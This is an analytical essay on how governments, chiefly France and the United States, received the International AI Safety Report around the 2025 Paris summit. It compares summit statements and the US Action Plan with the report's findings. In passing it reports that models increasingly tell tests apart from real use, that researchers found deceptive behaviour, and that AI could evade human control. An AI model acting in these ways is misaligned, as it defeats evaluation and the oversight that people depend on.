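# How governments received the International AI Safety Report after the 2025 Paris summit

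## What the report is and how to tell whether a government used it

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and includes the models behind chatbots and software agents. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how well existing methods manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it, and governments name the members of a panel that advises him. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after a new US administration took office. In February, governments met at a summit in Paris whose hosts had moved the agenda from safety towards investment. A second edition followed a year later. This timing makes the report a useful case for studying whether published scientific agreement about a risk still influences governments after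 their politics have turned away from it.

### Who commissioned it and who writes it

The project began in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union took part and agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the summit chair's statement, explains that governments wanted a shared understanding of the risks that would stay current as capabilities grew and could inform policy at home and abroad. The writers would only summarise existing research and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio and supplied a secretariat, which is now in its AI Security Institute (AISI).

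The rules of procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give most of the power to the chair, Bengio, who appoints the writers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments, meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy.

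An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. It had 75 contributors, and Bengio said he kept company representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. The 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors, and this time companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the text. The writers stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024. Before the edition appeared, OpenAI announced results from a model named o3 that beat every earlier system on several hard tests, and Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since his team finished writing.

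Shorter updates came out before the next full edition. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in New Delhi. Its scope is narrower, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

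### What the writers found

In both editions, the risks fall into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers deliberate harm done with AI, including fraud, fake sexual images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended harms, ranging from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI across society and the economy. Lost jobs are the main example in both editions, and the 2026 edition adds the weakening of people's judgement as they rely on AI tools.

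The evidence is much firmer for some of these risks than for others. Scams and sexual deepfakes were well established by January 2025, although nobody had reliable figures on how common they were. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and state-linked groups already used such tools. On biological weapons, they cited the safeguards that several developers added to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas.

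This unevenness leads to what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm. In the 2025 edition, Bengio gave the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

Safeguards were weak in 2025 and remained so in 2026. When the 2025 edition appeared, no known method could reliably stop a model from producing even plainly unsafe output, and developers could seldom explain why a model had given a particular answer. A year later, it was harder to get harmful answers from models, but users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished a test from real use. In 2025, twelve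 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks. Most such measures remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of them into law.

### How far the experts agree

The agreement on record is narrower than the phrase "scientific consensus" suggests. Contributors to the 2025 edition broadly accepted that several harms were already real, that the available safeguards had serious limits, and that AI systems of the time could not escape human control. They thought progress in the coming years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and they disagreed about the timing and likelihood of further harm. Some experts put harm on the scale of whole societies decades away, others put it within a few years, and opinions on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. Bengio wrote that a consensus on the risks was "still being forged". Ciarán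 Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, objected in the interim report that its language was too negative, that it could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might take it less seriously as a result. These disagreements matter when judging a government that does little, because a minister can doubt that catastrophe is near without contradicting either edition. Claiming that today's safeguards are good enough, however, would contradict much of both.

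### What it means for a government to back the report

Countries described in press releases and news stories as "backing" an edition of the report have named a panel member and allowed their names to appear in the published list. This doesn't mean they accept the findings. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text "does not represent the views" of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent", but adds above the list of countries that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy.

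The UK government's press release for the 2025 edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, names the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, as the report's inspiration. The comparison is generous to the AI report, because governments don't approve its text. Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown those summaries afterwards.

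The number of countries involved is also easy to overstate, because the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations" combined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the exact figure as 29 countries, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The 2025 edition had 30 countries, including the United States, which is missing from the 2026 edition.

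Not all the nominees speak for ministers. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* has Canada's chief science advisor, an official from Switzerland's economics department, a Sony executive for Japan and a university professor for Brazil. A professor's comments on a draft commit a cabinet to very little. The same page gives members one job at home, to "share and promote the findings", and some governments have done at least that. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a page on the industry department's website, summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu. Such backing shows that a government was willing to be associated with the findings, but not that anyone in it used them.

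### Kinds of use, and kinds of refusal

Scholars of public policy have argued for half a century over what it means to use research. The usual starting point is the sociologist Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), which describes seven meanings. Later writers have mostly worked with shorter lists, and three kinds of use are enough for judging whether a government used the International AI Safety Report.

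Instrumental use means using research directly to make a decision. The US National Research Council's review *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the census as its clearest example. Officials put the population count into a formula to calculate how many congressional seats each state gets. The equivalent for the AI report would be a regulator adding post-release monitoring to a draft rule because it learned from the report that models can behave differently when they are being tested.

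Conceptual use changes how officials understand a problem without determining any particular decision. For example, a ministry that had treated AI as a consumer protection issue might read about the evidence dilemma and start asking which early signs of danger should trigger action.

Symbolic use lends authority to a position the government already holds. For example, a minister might decide to fund a testing institute and then quote Bengio in the speech announcing it. Some scholars distinguish citing evidence tactically, for or against a proposal, from gathering information as a ritual, with no intention of taking it seriously. The two look much alike in government documents, and "symbolic" can cover both.

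Governments are unlikely to have made much instrumental use of the report. Weiss thought it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a policy decision directly. The National Research Council cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011, and it shares the view that officials use science more often to justify an opinion than to change one. The Council still sees some value in this, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore. It also concedes that the boundaries between the categories are unclear and that officials themselves may be unable to say how they used a piece of research. A label such as "symbolic" is therefore a judgement based on documents and dates, and officials' motives mostly remain unknown.

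Governments can also decline to use the report, and here too it helps to keep the cases apart. Omission is a document about the risks of general-purpose AI, from a body that had every reason to know the report, with no mention of it. Dismissal is open: an official names the report or its central findings and rejects them. Withdrawal means that a government backed one edition and would not back the next. An omission may be an oversight or a house style, so it is weak evidence taken singly, while a withdrawal is a choice that somebody had to make. (The word itself can mislead. On the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) a banner announces that the publication "was withdrawn", but only because the report had moved to a site of its own.)

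### Testing a document

Checking whether a law, strategy or speech refers to the report requires the full text, including annexes and footnotes, because summaries tend to drop references. The search terms are "International AI Safety Report", the older title "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", and "Bengio". Documents from 2023 and early 2024 may instead use "State of the Science", the project's name until the UK government rebranded it. For texts in other languages, the search also needs to include the translated title; the UK published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Every hit needs to be read, because Bengio has written much besides this report.

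It also matters which edition the document cites and for which claim. A footnote supporting the reason for a new duty on developers is stronger evidence of use than one on how fast AI is improving. The claim is worth checking against the report, because readers easily mistake findings for advice. For example, the IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, wrote that the 2026 edition "recommends" layering several approaches to risk management. The report described layering as more robust but made no policy recommendations.

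Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that a government used the report. In the 2026 edition, "systemic risks" are risks that result from the wide deployment of AI across society. In the EU's AI Act, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the same term refers to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. Repeated use of "systemic risk" in a European text therefore probably reflects the Act.

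The last and hardest question is whether the decision would have differed without the report. Dates give the best evidence. If a ministry had already published a draft of the same rule before January 2025, the 2025 edition cannot have produced it, although the interim report might have. Successive drafts can show that a provision appeared soon after an edition did. Other sources matter too, since a claim with five references would still have support without one of them. An election, a serious incident or a startling new model may also explain a policy change that came a few months after publication.

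A citation alone does not show that a government used the report. About a hundred experts contributed to it and it lists many countries near the front, so officials will naturally cite it when they want a respectable source for a policy they have already settled on.

The absence of a citation is just as hard to interpret. Because the report summarises existing research, an official can take the same finding from the original study and never mention the report. Legislators seldom cite sources in statutes. Conceptual use may leave no written trace, since Weiss described ideas filtering into officials' thinking over long periods, often in a partial or oversimplified form. Panel members can also pass on findings in person. Juha Heikkilä, the EU's nominee on the panel, is an adviser at the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under EU law. He could share what he learned on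 the panel with the colleagues who apply the rules without anyone recording the source.

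## France and the Paris summit of February 2025

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, twelve days after the 2025 edition was published, and gave governments their first chance to use it together. The UK government had presented the edition as evidence for the talks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the finished report among the week's expected results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had also agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, and companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by then. Little of this came up in the main sessions, and the statement that 58 countries signed does not mention the report.

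### From safety to action

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas the UK had called its own the AI Safety Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" meant adopting the technology. The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, global governance, and "trusted AI", which included safety. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, said the organisers were broadening the conversation.

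The French plan was older than both the 2025 edition and the new US administration. In July 2024, Pouget (2024) urged Paris to hone its "alternative vision" in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. Working groups for the summit's five tracks had been meeting since that summer, according to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The change of administration in Washington can't have started France's change of approach, although it may have strengthened it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Paris was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities".

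Investment dominated the first day. In his closing speech that evening, President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, much of it for data centres (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He said France was "back in the race", with 35 sites available and 90 terawatt-hours of electricity exported the year before, so companies only had to "plug, baby, plug". He promised to streamline permits as the state had done for the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and left regulation and the public interest to the leaders' meeting the next day. He didn't mention the report, but this means little in a speech aimed at investors. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing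 out" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

### Where Bengio presented the report

Bengio presented the report in Paris at events outside the main programme. At the École normale supérieure, a university in the city, he said that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was steadily appearing (Hürriyet Daily News, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*). He also said that DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model released the month before, had sped up the race between companies. On 11 February he spoke at a conference on testing AI that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) had organised with Microsoft and other partners.

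At the university, the report's chair added that he was most scared by "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years". This was his own fear, and the 2025 edition records no agreement about such a possibility, but people who heard about the report from him could easily have confused his view with its findings.

Several participants accused the organisers of hiding the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that they relegated discussion of it to "a back room", while other organisations hastily arranged sessions in hotels around Paris on security threats and company safety frameworks. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, also reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the report was discussed in a back room while corporate executives appeared on the main stage. Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit had pushed the report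 into a side event "and ignored it completely".

All of these critics had wanted a summit about safety, and some of their claims go too far. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the programme also left out any follow-up from the companies that had made promises in Seoul. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, whose author spoke on a panel about trust, AI governance and industry commitments in the Grand Palais, the main venue. The complaint about omission is better founded for the report itself, since both presentations of it that can be traced took place outside the Grand Palais.

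### Bouverot's "science fiction" remark

The best-known charge against the organisers is that Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, says she called them "science fiction" and asserted that there is "no evidence" for them. Both phrases come from an interview published in early February, where she used them about different things. When discussing the possibility that AI might escape human control, which was missing from the Paris agenda, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She was describing the mood at the time of the Bletchley summit, when ChatGPT was new, when she said, "There was a bit of a science fiction moment."

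She contrasted AI with science fiction several times. In the press kit she wrote of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". On 5 February she told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that the more people tried AI, the more they saw it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). In her opening address she called for a move from science fiction to real-world applications, according to *AI Action Summit*, a diary of the event by the trade association techUK. She also used the address to criticise the "exaggerated fears" of people who worked on AI safety, the New York Times reported in *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025). Banners in the hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

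Bouverot's critics conflated two of her remarks, but they didn't misread her attitude. The 2025 edition of the report partly supports her view of the AI systems of the time, but its contributors were divided about later ones. A lack of present danger would also not mean a lack of evidence, and Transformer pointed out that researchers were already finding deceptive behaviour in models. Bouverot had dismissed the most disputed risk in the report without rejecting the report as a whole.

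In the same interview she said the organisers wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". The 2025 edition was an attempt to establish that level, but she didn't mention it when she set out the summit's aims to the parliamentary committee a week after the report was published.

### The statement, paragraph by paragraph

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six paragraphs. In the first, the signatories name science, solutions (above all open models) and policy standards as the three principles for their work. They list science first but include no scientific findings about AI. The second paragraph is about making AI "human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and helping developing countries build their own capacity.

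The third paragraph, by far the longest, begins by listing existing international work on AI, including UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, the African Union's strategy, and the efforts of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The list omits the report, which had the backing of 30 countries and would have fitted naturally there. The paragraph then sets out six broad priorities, from wider access to sustainability, followed by the practical measures: a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

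In the fourth paragraph, the signatories reaffirm their commitment to start an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" at the UN. They also ask for governance efforts to complement one another and avoid duplication, but they do not mention the existing International AI Safety Report. The report's future was a practical question at the time, because the UK government had said in January that it would provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home for the report.

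The statement's fifth paragraph covers safety in three sentences. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not mention the report, which those summits had also launched. They promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risks" in the statement. The sixth paragraph lists forthcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but does not mention another edition of the report.

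The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which France had signed, was much more direct than the Paris statement. In a passage that Transformer quotes, governments warned that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They also committed to risk-based policies. Fifteen months later, the Paris statement omitted misuse by criminals or terrorists, loss of control, and the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

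Timing explains part of this. Transformer obtained a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January, one day after the 2025 edition of the report appeared, and the final text is the same apart from small edits. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states had endorsed the statement by 6 February, before the summit opened, so the talks in Paris could hardly have altered it. But governments had had access to the interim report since May 2024, and their nominees, including France's, had been able to comment on drafts of the full report, so the organisers must have known about it.

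American pressure is another possible explanation for why the statement left out existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US had insisted on a statement without any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement included the environment and the UN anyway, and the US refused to sign it. Since the organisers were willing to defy the US on those two points, its demands are a poor explanation for this omission, especially as the programme already left out loss of control.

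### Who signed, and why it says little about the report

The official list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website matches the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Other counts circulate because the first English release had 73 entries. It listed Estonia twice, omitted Cambodia, and included organisations such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face. In March, Céline Calvez, a French member of parliament, claimed that more than a hundred countries had signed, but that was roughly the number that took part. The Élysée also left open the possibility of later signatures, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

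Of the 30 countries on the 2025 panel, 24 are on the official list:

- **Signed:** Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Not on the list:** Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

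The other 34 signatories, among them Cambodia, Monaco and the Vatican, had no national member on the panel.

The text that governments signed in Paris was a diplomatic statement about access, energy and work. It did not mention the scientific project that governments had agreed to take part in by naming panel members, so the split between the 24 and the six does not show which of them supported the report. The UK, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign partly because it found the text too weak on national security. The US, which wanted less talk of risk altogether, also refused, after Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

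The absence of the remaining four from the list of signatories doesn't prove that they refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had declined, but did not name them. Australia signed and did not see itself as abandoning safety. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

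### The critics

Bengio called for heavier international regulation in his talk at the École normale supérieure. He said that without government intervention he didn't know "how we're going to get through this", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, called the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency because the technology was moving so fast. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had appealed to the hosts before the summit. He called it "a big fork in the road", according to The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*.

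Some of this criticism depends on forecasts that the report doesn't endorse. Transformer contrasted the summit with Amodei's prediction of human-level AI by 2027, or "almost certainly no later than 2030". The 2025 edition left the pace of progress open, so a minister could doubt Amodei's dates without contradicting it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of AISI, objected that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems, a complaint that doesn't depend on any forecast. The weakness of existing safeguards was among the firmest findings in the 2025 edition, and governments could have acted on it whatever they believed about when human-level AI would arrive.

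Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomes the change. It argues that policymakers settled on the term "AI safety" in 2023 because they didn't want to endorse fears of human extinction but were afraid to dismiss them completely, and the phrase was vague enough to cover both positions. On this account, the summit lost little by dropping the phrase. The account is a weaker argument for dropping the report, because the report had separated established harms from disputed ones.

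### The French reply

In the UK government's press release of 29 January, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised the work of Bengio and his team and said that it "must be perpetuated in the long term". She called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". She was using the report symbolically, to support France's existing policy of AI adoption.

The organisers also argued that it was time to move from establishing the science to building tools. In the press kit's section on trusted AI, they credited Bletchley with starting work on a "solid scientific consensus", an allusion to the report without naming it, and wrote that "the time has come" for open technical tools and common standards. This was a reasonable way to plan a summit, but it assumed more agreement than Bengio had found. In the same section, they promised work on cybersecurity and on serious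 risks from malicious use, but did not mention loss of control.

They also argued that AI's effects on work, energy use and the concentration of power are risks. They cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and warned that a few private companies were coming to control a technology that whole countries depended on. The summit produced Current AI, a foundation for open and public interest projects with an initial €400 million, and a coalition for sustainable AI. Nick Moës of the AI governance think tank The Future Society called the energy observatory an "important step forward", but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

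This is the best part of the French defence, and it makes the omission of the report harder to understand. The 2025 edition covers both job losses and environmental damage, so the organisers could have cited it in support of their own agenda without mentioning loss of control. They may have thought of it as a British project about catastrophe, or they may have finished most of their text before it came out.

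Chappaz defended the summit before the foreign affairs committee on 18 March, calling it an immense success (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She said that the joint declaration aimed to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive areas, but the declaration contains no such provision. Her opening statement covered investment, data centres, sovereignty and cyberattacks, and didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which she had praised seven weeks earlier.

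She was more specific about INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security that France had set up on the eve of the summit. Christelle D'Intorni, an opposition member, asked what resources it would have and whether it would be just a small observatory. Chappaz gave no budget, but replied that the government had chosen to pool the strengths of existing institutes, such as the computer science institute Inria, to avoid the cost of another body. They would assess the safety and transparency of models, check compliance with the EU's AI Act and share methods with safety institutes abroad. Bradley had found this kind of government testing missing from the draft statement. Chappaz attributed France's work on AI safety to the emergence of the technology and the adoption of the AI Act, which was already law when the 2025 edition appeared.

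## The United States from the Paris speech to the refusal to back the 2026 edition

The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of its Expert Advisory Panel. The Biden administration had put him there. When the UK government announced the panel in early 2024, The Independent described Khan as senior adviser to the commerce secretary on critical and emerging technologies. The report came out nine days after Donald Trump took office. His administration inherited the seat on the panel, but nobody in it had chosen to back the report. The 2026 edition was the first that Trump officials had to decide whether to back.

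### Biden's order and its replacement

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main federal policy on AI risk. Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Its definition of those models listed three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. On 23 January, Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for an action plan.

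The revocation came before the 2025 edition, so it can't have been a reaction to it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was an objection to rules that might follow, and it did not dispute the evidence for the three dangers.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a fuller case in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and warned that layers of precautionary rules had discouraged innovation and investment in the EU. If similar rules held back American companies, it argued, authoritarian states would fill the gap. R Street addressed only one half of the evidence dilemma, the danger of acting too early, and had no answer to the danger of waiting too long.

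### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February, Vance told the assembled governments that his subject was "AI opportunity" and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He had been vice president for three weeks, and the Associated Press called the speech his first major policy address (*JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, Los Angeles Times).

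Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

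In the speech, Vance treated safety mainly as a distraction. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also said that those who demanded safety rules most aggressively were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market, and that governments should ask whether such a rule would benefit the public or the company.

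Vance's argument is serious, because large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put small ones out of business. He gave the example of small firms struggling with the EU's data protection law. But the argument fits the events of that week less well. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the most established companies in the field, was in Paris for the summit and told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times. The argument also doesn't apply to the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no regulation and whose writers came from universities and research institutes. The 2025 edition lists market concentration among the systemic risks, a concern its contributors shared with Vance, who warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI.

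Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who feared for workers were missing the point. No one could know that AI would never replace people, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report did not support the claim. The report left open how fast AI would progress and counted job losses among the risks.

Vance did take seriously the danger of authoritarian regimes using AI. He said they had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, spy on people and spread propaganda, and that his administration would block such efforts, "full stop". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He did not discuss AI systems that malfunction or escape control, although other officials were concerned about them. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who oversees NATO's modernisation, warned that without ways to control AI "we will lose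 control of everything".

Vance did not mention the report. He rejected its subject, and so never had to dispute its evidence.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Four months later, on 3 June, the Commerce Department, which had nominated Khan, announced that its testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

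The tasks the same statement gives CAISI break less with the past than Lutnick's remarks do. CAISI stays inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a comment for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

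Two of CAISI's other tasks match Vance's priorities. It is to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, other covert behaviour and foreign influence, and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The second task is unusual for a scientific testing body, and it puts CAISI on one side of the international argument about AI rules.

The department also said that CAISI would concentrate its testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples concern national security, which seems to have been the real criterion. They don't match the strength of the evidence, although "demonstrable" sounds like an answer to the evidence dilemma in which the government deals only with risks that somebody can demonstrate. Scams and sexual deepfakes were among the best-established harms when the 2025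 edition appeared, and neither is on the list. The case for worrying about biological weapons rested mostly on tests of models' knowledge and capabilities, since nobody had pointed to an attack.

### The Action Plan beside the report's list of risks

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after the 2025 edition. The signatories of its introduction were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan's declared aim is American "dominance" in AI, and its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government. Most of the plan's measures assign work to federal agencies, and it places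 few duties on the companies that build frontier models.

The risks in the left-hand column below come from the contents page of the 2025 edition.

| Risk in the 2025 edition | What the Action Plan contains |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Testing of frontier models; a centre for sharing information on threats |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testing of frontier models; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
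| Harm through fake content | Measures against sexual deepfakes and forged evidence in court; nothing on scams |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Checks on Chinese models for propaganda; removal of "misinformation" from NIST's risk framework |
| Unreliable systems | Research on why models behave as they do and how to make them robust |
| Bias | A ban on federal purchases of models with "ideological bias" |
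| Loss of control | No mention as a risk; some research on "AI control systems" |
| Job losses | A research hub and retraining |
| Market concentration | No mention as a risk; help for start-ups that need computing power |
| Environmental damage | No mention as a risk; faster permits for data centres |
| Copyright infringement | Nothing |

America's AI Action Plan is closest to the International AI Safety Report on weapons and hacking. The plan warned that leading models could soon create "novel national security risks" and gave CAISI the lead in testing for them with the developers. Officials also had a competitive reason for the tests, because American models were ahead and the risks found in them would show what foreign adversaries would soon have.

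The plan's strictest safety measure would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Officials wanted to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would affect laboratories and their suppliers, but not AI developers.

The Action Plan describes the inner workings of AI models in terms very close to those of the 2025 edition. It says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such work would also help against loss of control, but the reason given in the plan is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Biden's order had named the evasion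 of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the Action Plan includes weapons and cyberattacks but omits the evasion of human control.

America's AI Action Plan does address some systemic harms. It calls for the Department of Labor to set up a research hub to study AI's effects on employment, with scenarios for different levels of impact, and suggests funding retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the introduction's promise that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. They are also more cautious than Vance's speech in Paris. The plan is less receptive to concerns about environmental damage. Its introduction promises to "reject radical climate dogma", and it orders NIST to delete references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework.

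The 2025 edition and the plan each have a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The section in the 2025 edition covers how these models affect the other risks, while the one in the plan covers their value to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad.

The plan does not cite the International AI Safety Report, but all 30 of its footnotes are to American government documents. Fourteen cite statutes and ten cite presidential orders or memoranda. The other six cite two memos from the White House budget office, two NIST publications, a Department of Energy page and Vance's speech in Paris. Because the plan cites no outside research, the report's absence is only weak evidence of a deliberate snub.

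The overlap is equally weak evidence that the administration used the report. Biden's order of October 2023 already covered weapons and cyberattacks before Bengio's team began writing the report, and researchers already knew that a model's answers are hard to explain. The plan would probably have been much the same without the report. Still, the administration accepted a good part of the report's findings about malicious use and unreliable models, while its vice president was telling other governments that safety was the wrong subject.

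### What the United States withheld in February 2026

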